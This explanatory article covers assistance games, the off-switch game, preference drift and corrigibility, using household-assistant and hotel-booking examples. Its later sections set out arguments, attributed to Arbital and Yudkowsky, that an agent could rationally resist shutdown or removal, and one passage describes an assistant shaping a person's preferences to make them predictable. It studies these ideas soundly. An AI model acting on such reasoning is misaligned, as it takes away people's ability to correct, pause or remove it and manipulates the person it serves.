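# Does ongoing preference drift keep AI assistants uncertain and willing to be corrected?

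## Assistance agents and preferences that change

An assistance agent is an AI system designed to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them in advance. It learns about them from what the person does, requests and objects to. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed much of the theory from the mid-2010s as an alternative to giving a machine a fixed objective. Their safety argument is that an agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person stop it, because the attempt to stop it is evidence about what the person wants.

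The argument that the agent will accept correction depends on its uncertainty about a person's preferences, and the standard theory assumes those preferences stay the same. If they do, an agent that watches the person for long enough may have little left to learn. But real people's preferences change, so the agent might never finish learning and therefore never lose its reason to accept correction.

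A hypothetical household assistant runs the heating and plans dinners for one resident, Ines. She never states her ideal evening temperature, but she turns the dial when she is uncomfortable, and during the first winter the assistant works out that she likes about 20 degrees. By the third winter she prefers something closer to 22, and she sends back dinners she used to ask for. The assistant can act on its estimate of what she wants, or propose an action and wait for her answer. Ines can override it, pause it or have it removed.

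### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this situation its usual mathematical form, the assistance game. The game has two players, a human and an agent, who receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The 2016 version is also called CIRL, after the paper's title.

The game consists of a set of world states s, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the world moves from one state to the next, a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight, and a preference parameter θ that fixes what the human wants. It starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, the human chooses an action a_H and the agent an action a_R, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R;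 θ) and see each other's actions. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. In Ines's flat, s could be the room temperature, a_H a turn of the dial, a_R a change to the boiler, θ her ideal temperature, and R the negative of the squared difference between s and θ.

Because both players receive the same sum of rewards, Ines has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, without a programmer adding either as a separate goal. The shared reward also rules out plain imitation. An agent that watches someone fetch coffee every morning should conclude that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

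The agent never observes θ, so it acts on its belief, a probability distribution over the values θ might have. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each value by the chance that a person with that value would have acted as this person did, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the assistant thinks 20 and 22 degrees are equally likely to be Ines's ideal, and expects her to turn the dial up on 80 percent of evenings if her ideal is 22 and on 20 percent if it is 20. If she turns the dial up once, the probability of 22 degrees rises to 80 percent, and a second turn raises it to 94 percent.

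A small block-building game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on the robot's belief about what the human wants. The human wants one of two shapes, and the robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. The human's most informative move is the only good move for the wanted shape and one of two equally good moves for the other. If the robot's starting probability for the wanted shape is b, that move raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the result stays under one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the human does. The human cannot correct the robot in time, even though it shares the human's reward and updates correctly under its own assumption. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the robot avoids this error if it reads the human's moves as deliberate signals.

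The standard model of acting on a belief is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world, so it receives observations that depend on the state, keeps a probability distribution over possible states, and chooses its actions based on that distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any CIRL game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, in which each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ. For example, ten room temperatures and five possible ideal temperatures give fifty hidden states. The agent can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

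POMDPs are hard to solve, and for years researchers studied assistance games only in toy settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a house-building game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated builder placed or broke about 200 blocks when working alone and about 158 with the assistant, which built roughly a quarter of the house. Real players also finished with fewer actions when they had the assistant. In this game, θ is the plan of the finished house. The program samples it at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.

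### Letting theta move

The fixed θ is a deliberate simplification. The 2016 definition describes the reward parameters as "static". In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell presented CIRL as the base case of a larger class of games. He said on the podcast AXRP that the game people actually face has many players and "non-stationary rewards". *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) makes the same point about assistants based on language models, whose users revise what they want during the conversation.

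The only change needed to model preference drift is to replace the constant θ with a hidden state θₜ and a transition rule P(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ), which gives the probability of each preference next week given the preference this week. POMDPs already allow hidden states to change, so the rest of the model stays the same. *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) used this approach for a tenant whose heating preferences shift with the seasons, where the party trying to influence the tenant's choices does not see those shifts.

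When preferences can change, the agent must spread out its old belief to allow for changes since its last update before it considers any new behavior. Suppose the assistant is 94 percent sure that Ines prefers 22 degrees, and she has a 5 percent chance each week of switching from one ideal temperature to the other. After a week with no observations, the assistant should be only 90 percent sure.

Preferences can move in many ways. Three simple rules cover much of the range, and they leave the agent in quite different positions.

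Under a random walk, each week adds a small unpredictable step to wherever the preference already was:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + εₜ

Here εₜ has mean zero and variance q. The preference has no tendency to return to an earlier value, so without new observations, uncertainty about it keeps growing. If the weekly step has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, an assistant that knew Ines's ideal exactly and then observed nothing for a year would have an uncertainty (standard deviation) of about 2.2 degrees (0.3 times the square root of 52).

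A second rule pulls the preference back towards a long-run average μ:

θₜ₊₁ = μ + ρ(θₜ − μ) + εₜ, with ρ between 0 and 1

With ρ at 0.9, an ideal 2 degrees above the average this week will be 1.8 degrees above it next week, give or take the random step. The same weekly steps now add up to much less uncertainty. If an assistant knows μ and starts out sure of θ, its uncertainty will level off at about 0.7 degrees, even after a decade without new information from Ines.

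The third rule is a rare, sudden switch:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ with probability 1 − h, and a fresh draw from some distribution G with probability h

Preferences can switch suddenly, as when Ines gives up meat one Tuesday. If the chance of a switch, h, is 0.02 a week, one happens about every fifty weeks, and the chance of a whole year without one is 35 percent. An agent facing this kind of drift is nearly certain most of the time and usually right, but just after a switch it can be confident and wrong.

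These figures are for an agent that has stopped observing. Continued observation reduces uncertainty while drift adds to it, and the steady-state variance is the level at which these two effects balance.

### Drift the agent can and cannot affect

None of the three rules includes the agent's actions, so the drift they describe is exogenous. For example, Ines feels the cold more as she ages, whatever the assistant does with the boiler. Drift is influenceable when the agent's actions can change its speed or direction, and the transition rule then becomes P(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, aₜ). An assistant that keeps the flat at 23 degrees for two winters may accustom her to warmth, which raises μ. An assistant that rotates the same five dinners may make her tastes less changeable, which lowers q.

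*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose preferences the AI system can influence. In its "dynamic reward" decision process, a single transition rule determines how the world and the person's reward function change together, and the AI system's action can affect both. The rule does not settle which of the person's successive reward functions should be used to score the outcome, so that must be chosen separately.

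More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied the exogenous case in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They let θ change in every round but require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. Human and assistant can then learn to cooperate efficiently, with an average reward over many rounds of at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The guarantee fails if the sequence can react to past play. In a guessing game with three possible preferences and two signals, a hostile process can limit the pair to one success in two, however long they learn, while the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight would have managed at least two in three. Ines is not a hostile process, so this is a worst case rather than a forecast, but it shows that a guarantee proved for exogenous drift may not hold once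 preferences respond to what the players do.

### Changes that only look like drift

A person's behavior can change while their preferences stay the same. If Ines comes home exhausted and refuses a curry she would enjoy on any other night, her mood has changed. If she turns the heating down because the price of gas has doubled, she still likes warmth as much as before, but her circumstances have changed, and the model includes those in the state s. If she stops ordering her favorite fish after reading that it comes from a collapsing stock, she has new information about something she already cared about. Her preferences have changed only if she would choose differently even when her mood, circumstances and information stayed the same, as when she finds at fifty that the sweet wines she enjoyed in her thirties are cloying.

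The category of information also includes what people learn about their own tastes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a person trying different ways of arranging a desk. The person's choices change from week to week while their underlying preference stays the same, so a robot that treats each choice as what the person likes best will infer the wrong preference.

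Carroll and colleagues define θ more broadly, as the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, because all of it affects how the person evaluates what the AI system does. Under this definition a bad mood counts as drift, and θ changes far more often than under the narrow one. Anyone who claims that drift will keep an agent uncertain therefore needs to specify which θ they mean.

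### Deference, corrigibility and the off switch

Preference drift is supposed to protect deference, which means letting the human decide whether an action goes ahead when the agent could act without asking. The assistant defers when it drafts a grocery order and waits for Ines to approve it.

Corrigibility is the wider property of not resisting shutdown, correction or modification, even when the agent's goals are wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set four requirements for a corrigible system in *Corrigibility*. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Finally, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

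An agent can be uncertain and seek information, yet still fail that test if its programmers gave it the wrong goal and it is uncertain only about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine a system told to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if its programmers tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

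Corrigibility does not have to depend on uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company wants its model Claude to behave, includes a firm rule against undermining appropriate human oversight. The rule holds even where breaking it would prevent a far more dangerous bioweapons attack by another actor, and Anthropic accepts that downside for the sake of predictability. Corrigibility also does not guarantee a good result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which treats deference as one component of corrigibility among several, proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent, so a system can have either without the other.

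Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists three reasons for changing an AI agent's goal: someone specified it badly, the agent learned it wrongly, or the desired goal has changed over time. The third is preference drift, which gives people a lasting need to correct their assistants, whether or not it gives the assistants a reason to cooperate.

Stopping an agent also comes in degrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graded interventions, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for procedures that let an agent resume safely if the interruption proves unwarranted. The difference between a pause and termination is large for an agent that weighs expected value. If an assistant's help is worth one unit a day to Ines for the next year, a one-day pause loses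 one unit, and the assistant may come back better informed, though her tastes may have drifted a little while it was off. Permanent removal loses up to 365 units, less whatever a replacement would provide. An agent could therefore have good reason to accept every pause and still calculate that it should avoid removal. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of goal update, so on that view accepting shutdown is part of the same problem as accepting correction.

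### Two rival answers

One hopeful view is that changing human preferences keep an assistant deferential, without anyone having to design that safeguard. In the off-switch game, a one-round model, an agent can act, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision. If it is unsure whether the human wants the action, it can do better by waiting, provided the human judges well enough. Observation reduces that uncertainty when θ is fixed. But if θ keeps changing, last winter's evidence becomes outdated, and the agent has to keep consulting Ines to find out what she wants now.

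The other answer, from the same facts, is that drift gives the agent a reason to stabilize the person's preferences. An agent makes more mistakes when the preferences it serves keep changing, and those mistakes lower the reward it shares with the human. If the assistant can influence how Ines's preferences change, it could reduce those mistakes by asking her again, but also by keeping her habits regular, leaving new dishes off the menu, and settling her into tastes that are easy to predict and satisfy.

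## Why an agent unsure of human preferences accepts shutdown

An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue that objective once it is switched off. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to resist shutdown because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

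*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason. It presents a small assistance game in which the agent makes one decision and the human makes at most one.

### Three moves

The agent is considering an action, such as booking a hotel or changing the heating. Let U be the value of that action to the human, compared with the agent doing nothing. The human knows U, which may be negative, while the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

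| Agent's move | Payoff if the human would stop the action | Payoff if the human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

Both players receive the payoff shown. U depends on the preference parameter θ, so an agent that is unsure about θ may also be unsure about U. But it can be unsure about θ and still know that an action is good. In the household example, with the same squared-distance reward, Ines's ideal temperature is equally likely to be 20 or 22 degrees. If the flat is at 12 degrees, heating it to 20 raises her reward by 64 units if her ideal is 20 and by 96 if it is 22. She would allow it either way, so the assistant gains nothing by asking. But raising the temperature from 20 to 22 increases her reward by 4 units if her ideal is 22 and lowers it by 4 if it is 20, so whether the assistant should do it depends on her answer.

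### Why a rational veto never lowers expected value

A rational human allows the action if its value to them, U, is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. If the agent waits for the human to decide, it therefore gets U or 0, whichever is larger. It always gets U if it acts without waiting and 0 if it switches itself off, so neither option can do better than waiting.

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the agent's best choice without waiting. With a rational human, this is

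Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the agent's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem has two parts. Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the agent is sure of the sign of U, then Δ is zero and waiting only ties with its best alternative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, the middle of the range. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. The bookings she rejects are worth 0. Asking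 first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

Those 8 units are the expected harm that Alice's veto prevents, a 40 percent chance of an unwelcome booking multiplied by an average loss of 20. If the range ran from −60 to 40, the average value would be −10, so the assistant would switch itself off if it couldn't ask. Asking would still be worth 8, because Alice would approve the booking in the 40 percent of cases in which she wants the hotel. With a rational human, Δ always equals the smaller of the expected harm from acting when U is negative and the expected benefit from acting when U is positive.

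The theorem holds even if the agent is very confident. Neth considers an assistant that thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, and so is 90 percent sure that Alice wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant should still ask, but its incentive to do so has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

An agent has a positive incentive to leave the switch working only if it expects the human to be more likely to stop bad actions than good ones. Suppose instead that a faulty power supply shuts the assistant down half the time, whatever the hotel is like. In the original example, leaving the booking exposed to that fault would be worth only 5, so the assistant would do better to work around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning. An agent that treats the human as a random hazard has no such incentive either.

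The theorem is closely related to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the decision-maker maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. According to Russell, AI researchers long ignored uncertainty about rewards because an agent that can learn nothing more about the reward behaves exactly as if the reward were equal to its average. An assistant that can't consult Alice would book the hotel whether its value was certain to be 10 or could be anywhere from −40 to 60, but the two cases differ once it can ask her.

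Neth points out that an agent that waits both gathers information and has to accept the human's answer, so it cannot book the hotel after Alice says no. The agent would never have reason to override a perfectly rational Alice, but it might if she can make mistakes.

### How the size of the incentive depends on the belief

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, lets the agent's average estimate and its uncertainty vary separately. If the agent's belief about U is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the human is rational, then

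Δ = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

The formula is a special case of a more general one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved for normal beliefs. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and let π′ be its slope. Then

Δ = s²·E[π′(U)] − |m|·P(correction)

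where a correction means that the human overrides the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if these corrections had nothing to do with U. The first term is what it gains because the human is more likely to allow better actions. A rational human's π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so the average slope is the height of the agent's belief at zero, φ(m/s)/s. The human corrects the agent whenever U and m have opposite signs, which has probability Φ(−|m|/s). Substituting these two expressions gives the first formula.

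Divided by s, this quantity is the unit normal loss integral, which analysts use to calculate how much a decision-maker can expect to lose through uncertainty. In *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) trace the integral to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

| Mean m | Standard deviation s | Chance that U is negative | Δ |
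|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.2 | about 1 in 3.5 million | 0.00000001 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.080 |

With the mean at 1, halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the incentive to wait to about a twentieth. At 0.2 it is practically zero. Under the theorem the agent should still wait, but the game assumes that waiting has no downside. If asking had even a trivial downside, the agent would now do better to act without asking.

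The last two rows have the same spread but very different incentives. According to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a guide for health modelers, information has value only if it changes the decision. When the mean is far from zero, the human will almost always agree with the agent's best guess, so her answer will rarely change the decision. When the mean is zero, the agent has no best guess, so it has something to gain by asking even if its belief is narrow.

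A wider spread makes the agent's best guess more likely to be wrong, and makes wrong guesses worse on average. But it gives the agent much incentive to ask only if it is large relative to the mean's distance from zero. Suppose the assistant estimates that a boiler repair is worth 10 units to Ines, with a standard deviation of 2. In absolute terms it is ten times as uncertain as the agent in the last row, yet it has almost no incentive to ask, because it is nearly certain that she wants the repair. As further evidence narrows the spread towards zero, Δ shrinks towards zero too.

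### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop actions they would have liked and allow ones they will regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisy-choice rule, in which the human allows an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how unreliable the human is. Her decisions become perfectly rational as β approaches zero and approach random choice as it grows. With β equal to 1, she allows an action worth 3 units about 95 percent of the time and an action worth 0.1 units only about 52 percent of the time, so most of her mistakes involve actions that matter little.

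With such a human, waiting can lose more value than it gains. The clearest case is an agent that is certain of U. If it knows that the action is worth 1 and β is 1, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth only 0.73, because the human will stop the action 27 percent of the time. The agent learns nothing from her decision, so waiting only exposes it to her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary of their theorem that, for an agent certain of what the human wants, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Even then, waiting is only as good as the agent's best alternative.

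Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. The toddler might press a big red off switch for any reason or none, and could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the switch. They add that the example is about the toddler's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

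Most cases lie between the toddler and the perfectly rational adult. For a normal belief and this choice rule, the dividing line has a simple form. Waiting beats the alternatives exactly when

β < s² / (2|m|)

This condition compares the agent's reliability with the human's. Suppose m is positive, so the agent's best guess is to act, and the action is worth either u or −u. Given the agent's beliefs, the odds that acting is right are exp(2mu/s²) to 1. The odds that the human will choose correctly are exp(u/β) to 1. The human is therefore the better judge if 1/β is greater than 2m/s², and because u cancels, this holds however large or small the stakes are. When m is zero, the agent has no best guess, and any human who does better than chance is worth consulting.

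With m at 1 and s at 1, the agent waits for any human whose β is below 0.5. A human at that limit misjudges actions worth 1 or −1 about 12 percent of the time. If the agent is more confident, with s at 0.5, the limit on β falls to 0.125, and a human at that limit misjudges such actions only about once in 3,000 times.

The hotel example gives similar results with a simpler kind of mistake. Neth supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with the same small probability whether or not she wants the hotel. For the assistant that is 90 percent sure she wants it, booking without asking is better if her error rate is above about 1.2 percent. With the original range of −40 to 60, the assistant would still ask if her error rate were anywhere below about 31 percent.

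### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Beliefs need not be normal, and people's mistakes need not follow the noisy-choice rule. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. They represent a fallible human as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes the true one and sometimes its exact opposite. The agent's decision then depends on five numbers:

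- the probability p that the action is good
- its average benefit g if it is good
- its average harm b if it is bad
- the probability r₁ that the human allows a good action
- the probability r₂ that the human stops a bad one

The value of waiting is p·r₁·g − (1 − p)(1 − r₂)·b. The agent prefers waiting to acting at once if

(1 − p)·r₂·b > p·(1 − r₁)·g

The left side is the harm that the human's veto prevents, and the right side is the benefit that it blocks.

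In the original hotel example, p is 0.6, g is 30 and b is 20. Suppose Alice approves every booking she would like but, through inattention, rejects only one in ten of the others. Waiting is worth 10.8, slightly more than the 10 from booking at once, so the assistant still asks. If she instead rejects every bad booking but also half the good ones, waiting is worth only 9, and the assistant books without asking. An agent inclined to act can therefore have more reason to defer to someone who approves almost everything than to someone overcautious.

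The five numbers are enough only if the chance of a mistake does not depend on how much is at stake. Suppose half the good bookings are worth 1 and half are worth 59, for an average of 30, and Alice turns down half of them. Her mistakes lose an average of 0.5 per good booking if she turns down the ones worth 1, and 29.5 if she turns down the ones worth 59, but all five numbers are the same in both cases. The method of Wängberg and colleagues underestimates the value of waiting under the noisy-choice rule, where people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Weighting each mistake by the value it loses corrects this.

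### The two sources of deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about the human's preferences and its assumption that the human is good at choosing by them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise reports that the result is weaker when the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. The human also has to know enough about the situation to judge the action, an assumption that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxes.

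A designer might try to strengthen deference by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which the agent receives a noisy observation of a customer's preferences. Widening the agent's belief increased Δ, its incentive to defer. But the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give, and widening its belief further made it more deferential but less useful. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. The customer can veto a bad proposal, but the agent has to use what it has learned about her preferences to find a good one.

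## Why deference can fade when preferences stay fixed

The off-switch game contains a single decision, but an assistant may work for the same person for years. If her preferences never change, everything she does in that time adds to the evidence about the same θ.

### How fast the incentive shrinks

Suppose Ines's assistant decides every night whether to leave the heating on low until morning. The value of this to her, U, is the same every night. Each morning the assistant gets a rough reading of U from her behavior, such as whether she got up to open a window. A reading equals U plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance r. The assistant starts with a flat prior, which means that it treats no value of U as more likely than any other. After n readings, Bayes' rule gives it a normal belief whose mean m is the average reading and whose variance is

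s² = r/n

Quadrupling the number of readings halves the standard deviation s, and if θ is fixed, nothing increases it again. The table below assumes that r = 4 and that the true value and the average reading are both 1. The last column shows how unreliable a human who follows the noisy-choice rule can be before the assistant does better without her.

| Readings n | Standard deviation s | Δ with a rational human | Largest β at which the assistant waits |
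|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.396 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.00000001 | 0.02 |

Once n is large, Δ falls roughly in proportion to exp(−nU²/2r), much faster than the variance. The decline is slowest for an action whose true value is zero, because the average reading then stays close to zero. Even then, Δ is at most about 0.4 times s, which gives a maximum of 0.08 after 100 readings and 0.008 after 10,000.

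A perfectly rational human is always worth asking, but with a fallible one Δ eventually turns negative. Putting r/n into the earlier condition on β shows that the assistant waits only while

n < r / (2β|m|)

A person with a β of 0.1 would wrongly stop an action worth 1 only about once in 22,000 decisions. Even so, after 20 readings the assistant expects to do better without her. Doubling her reliability would only delay that point to 40 readings, because each reading improves the assistant's judgment but not hers.

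Households face new decisions all the time, and an assistant that is sure about the heating may be unsure about a new recipe. But if θ is fixed, what the assistant learns from one decision carries over to others, so over time it should meet fewer cases where it is unsure how Ines would answer.

### The option of learning first

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, uses this loss of uncertainty to argue that uncertainty alone cannot make an agent corrigible. An agent is fully updated when it has learned everything it can about its target.

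In Arbital's example, an agent believes that one of three utility functions is right, each with probability one third. A utility function assigns a score to every outcome, so each candidate corresponds to one possible value of θ. No outcome scores well on all three. The agent also believes that humans roughly follow the right function, so whatever they did without the agent would score fairly well on it.

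The agent comes to favor U₁ and starts acting on it. Then it sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are now equally likely. Suppose the agent would score 100 by acting on the right function, 0 by acting on a wrong one, and 40 with the best compromise between U₂ and U₃, while humans left to themselves would score 60.

| Option | Expected score |
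|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 50 |
| Compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 40 |
| Shut down and leave the humans to it | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right, then act on it | up to 100 |

Without the last row, the agent should shut down, even though it could do far better than the humans if it knew what they wanted. The case for shutting down gets stronger with more candidate functions. If there were 1,000, all equally likely, a blind guess would score 0.1 on average, so the agent should defer even to humans who would score only 1.

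The last row reverses the conclusion. If the agent can gather more evidence after avoiding shutdown, it prefers to avoid shutdown whenever its chance of identifying the right function is above 60 percent. This holds even if it starts with 1,000 candidates, as long as it can still learn which one is correct.

The off-switch game has no such option. A human who says no in that game cancels only one action, whereas in Arbital's example she also gives up everything the agent might have done for her later.

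### Why certainty later matters now

An agent can act on this reasoning long before it is certain. Suppose Ines gets 0.6 units of value a day from running the flat herself, 0.3 from an assistant that is still learning her tastes, and 1 from an assistant that knows them. A new assistant expects to need 100 days to learn them. If she removes it on the first day, she gets 219 units over the year. If it stays, she gets 30 units during the first 100 days and 265 during the rest, for a total of 295. The assistant therefore has a reason to avoid removal on the first day, even though Ines would do better without it that day. It would still have that reason if it expected to need 200 days.

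The assistant only has to expect that it will end up serving Ines better than she could serve herself; it doesn't have to know what it will learn about her. Arbital concludes more generally that a sufficiently advanced agent will behave as if it had already seen all the evidence, because it can predict where the learning will lead. An agent that would resist shutdown once fully updated would therefore resist it from the start.

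Stuart Russell disputes this in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He points out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it like any other. The agent might be using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes. Unless it is certain that observing is harmless, it has a reason to let the human decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. The agent can foresee that point and will protect itself until then.

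Which of them is right about Ines's flat depends on how she reached her decision to remove the assistant. If she has compared the whole year with and without it, and would remove it only if she were better off without it, then her decision shows that the figure of 295 is wrong, and the assistant should let her go ahead. But if she is only reacting to a bad first week, her decision is weak evidence about the rest of the year, and the assistant's calculation stands. Arbital's argument therefore requires an agent that thinks it can judge its own long-run value better than the human can, which a very capable agent could easily come to think.

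### Doubts that no evidence can settle

One possible fix is to give the agent doubts it can never resolve, so that it never becomes fully updated. Arbital finds that such doubts do not produce deference either.

Suppose the assistant cannot tell whether Ines cares more about comfort or about saving energy, and she would behave the same way in both cases. Heating the flat overnight is worth 6 units if she cares more about comfort and −2 if she cares more about energy. The two are equally likely, so the average is 2. On 30 percent of nights she stops the heating, for reasons unrelated to which she cares about more. Acting without asking is therefore worth 2, while waiting for her is worth 70 percent of that, or 1.4. The assistant acts without asking, just as it would if it knew the heating was worth exactly 2, even though it is still as uncertain as before.

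Deference requires a link between what the human does and what is good for her. An agent that can see this link can also learn from it, and so lose its uncertainty. Arbital considers a middle course in which human behavior is ambiguous because it scores fairly well on every remaining candidate for her preferences. But then the agent could probably find something that scores even better on all of them, and would not need the human.

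*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that safety researchers who rely on uncertainty should instead think about expected information gain, the average amount by which an agent expects future observations to change its belief. The post adds that this falls to zero quite fast as the agent operates.

A fixed θ also limits how much the agent can ever learn about it. If three values are equally likely at the start, all future observations together can provide at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about θ on average. The agent could have more to learn only if θ changed.

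### Whether a well-informed agent needs correcting

Defenders of the uncertainty approach object that Arbital's example assumes a faulty starting point. The humans' real utility function may not be among the three candidates, in which case the agent gives it zero probability from the beginning. Even if a designer includes it, the agent will still resist shutdown if it thinks the humans would be worse off without it. If the agent is right, the humans are making a mistake, and complying would help them harm themselves. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and false beliefs can defeat almost any safety scheme. On this view, the trouble comes partly from priors that leave out the true utility function and partly from competition between developers, which may favor agents that act effectively over agents with accurate beliefs.

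Other defenders accept that a fully updated agent would resist shutdown but see little wrong with that. In the discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one participant describes such an agent as "aligned but not corrigible". An agent would not have to learn everything to be useful. For example, a household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule is still useful if it cleans fairly regularly.

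A patient agent would also have good reason not to stop learning early. If it expected to act for a billion years, studying for the first thousand would take only a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the study had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything the agent did afterwards.

Critics answer that this moves the difficulty to the learning procedure, which now has to converge on the right preferences as data grows without limit. Many researchers want corrigibility because they doubt that anyone can write such a procedure. A designer who could write one could use it more safely by running it on the available data, inspecting the preferences it learned, and only then giving them to a powerful agent.

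The uncertainty approach could still be useful if the limit is far off. Agents might have plenty left to learn during the years when people most need to correct them, and advances in cognitive science might improve the learning procedure in time. But in that case uncertainty only gives people more time to make corrections, and they have to use it well.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how wrong the agent's final utility function could be. Russell says an agent could become certain of a terrible function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He adds that if maximizing a slightly wrong function still gave people 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the agent. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on a function far from human values, and that maximizing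 it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell's figure measures the error by its effect on the outcome. A designer can't use it to determine how accurate the learning rule has to be, because a small error in a utility function can lead to a very different outcome when a powerful agent maximizes it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It is uncertain about the color and eager to learn, but once people tell it the color is red, it needs nothing more from them. The blog doesn't take a side, and says the disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a model of human preferences that is wrong and can't be corrected.

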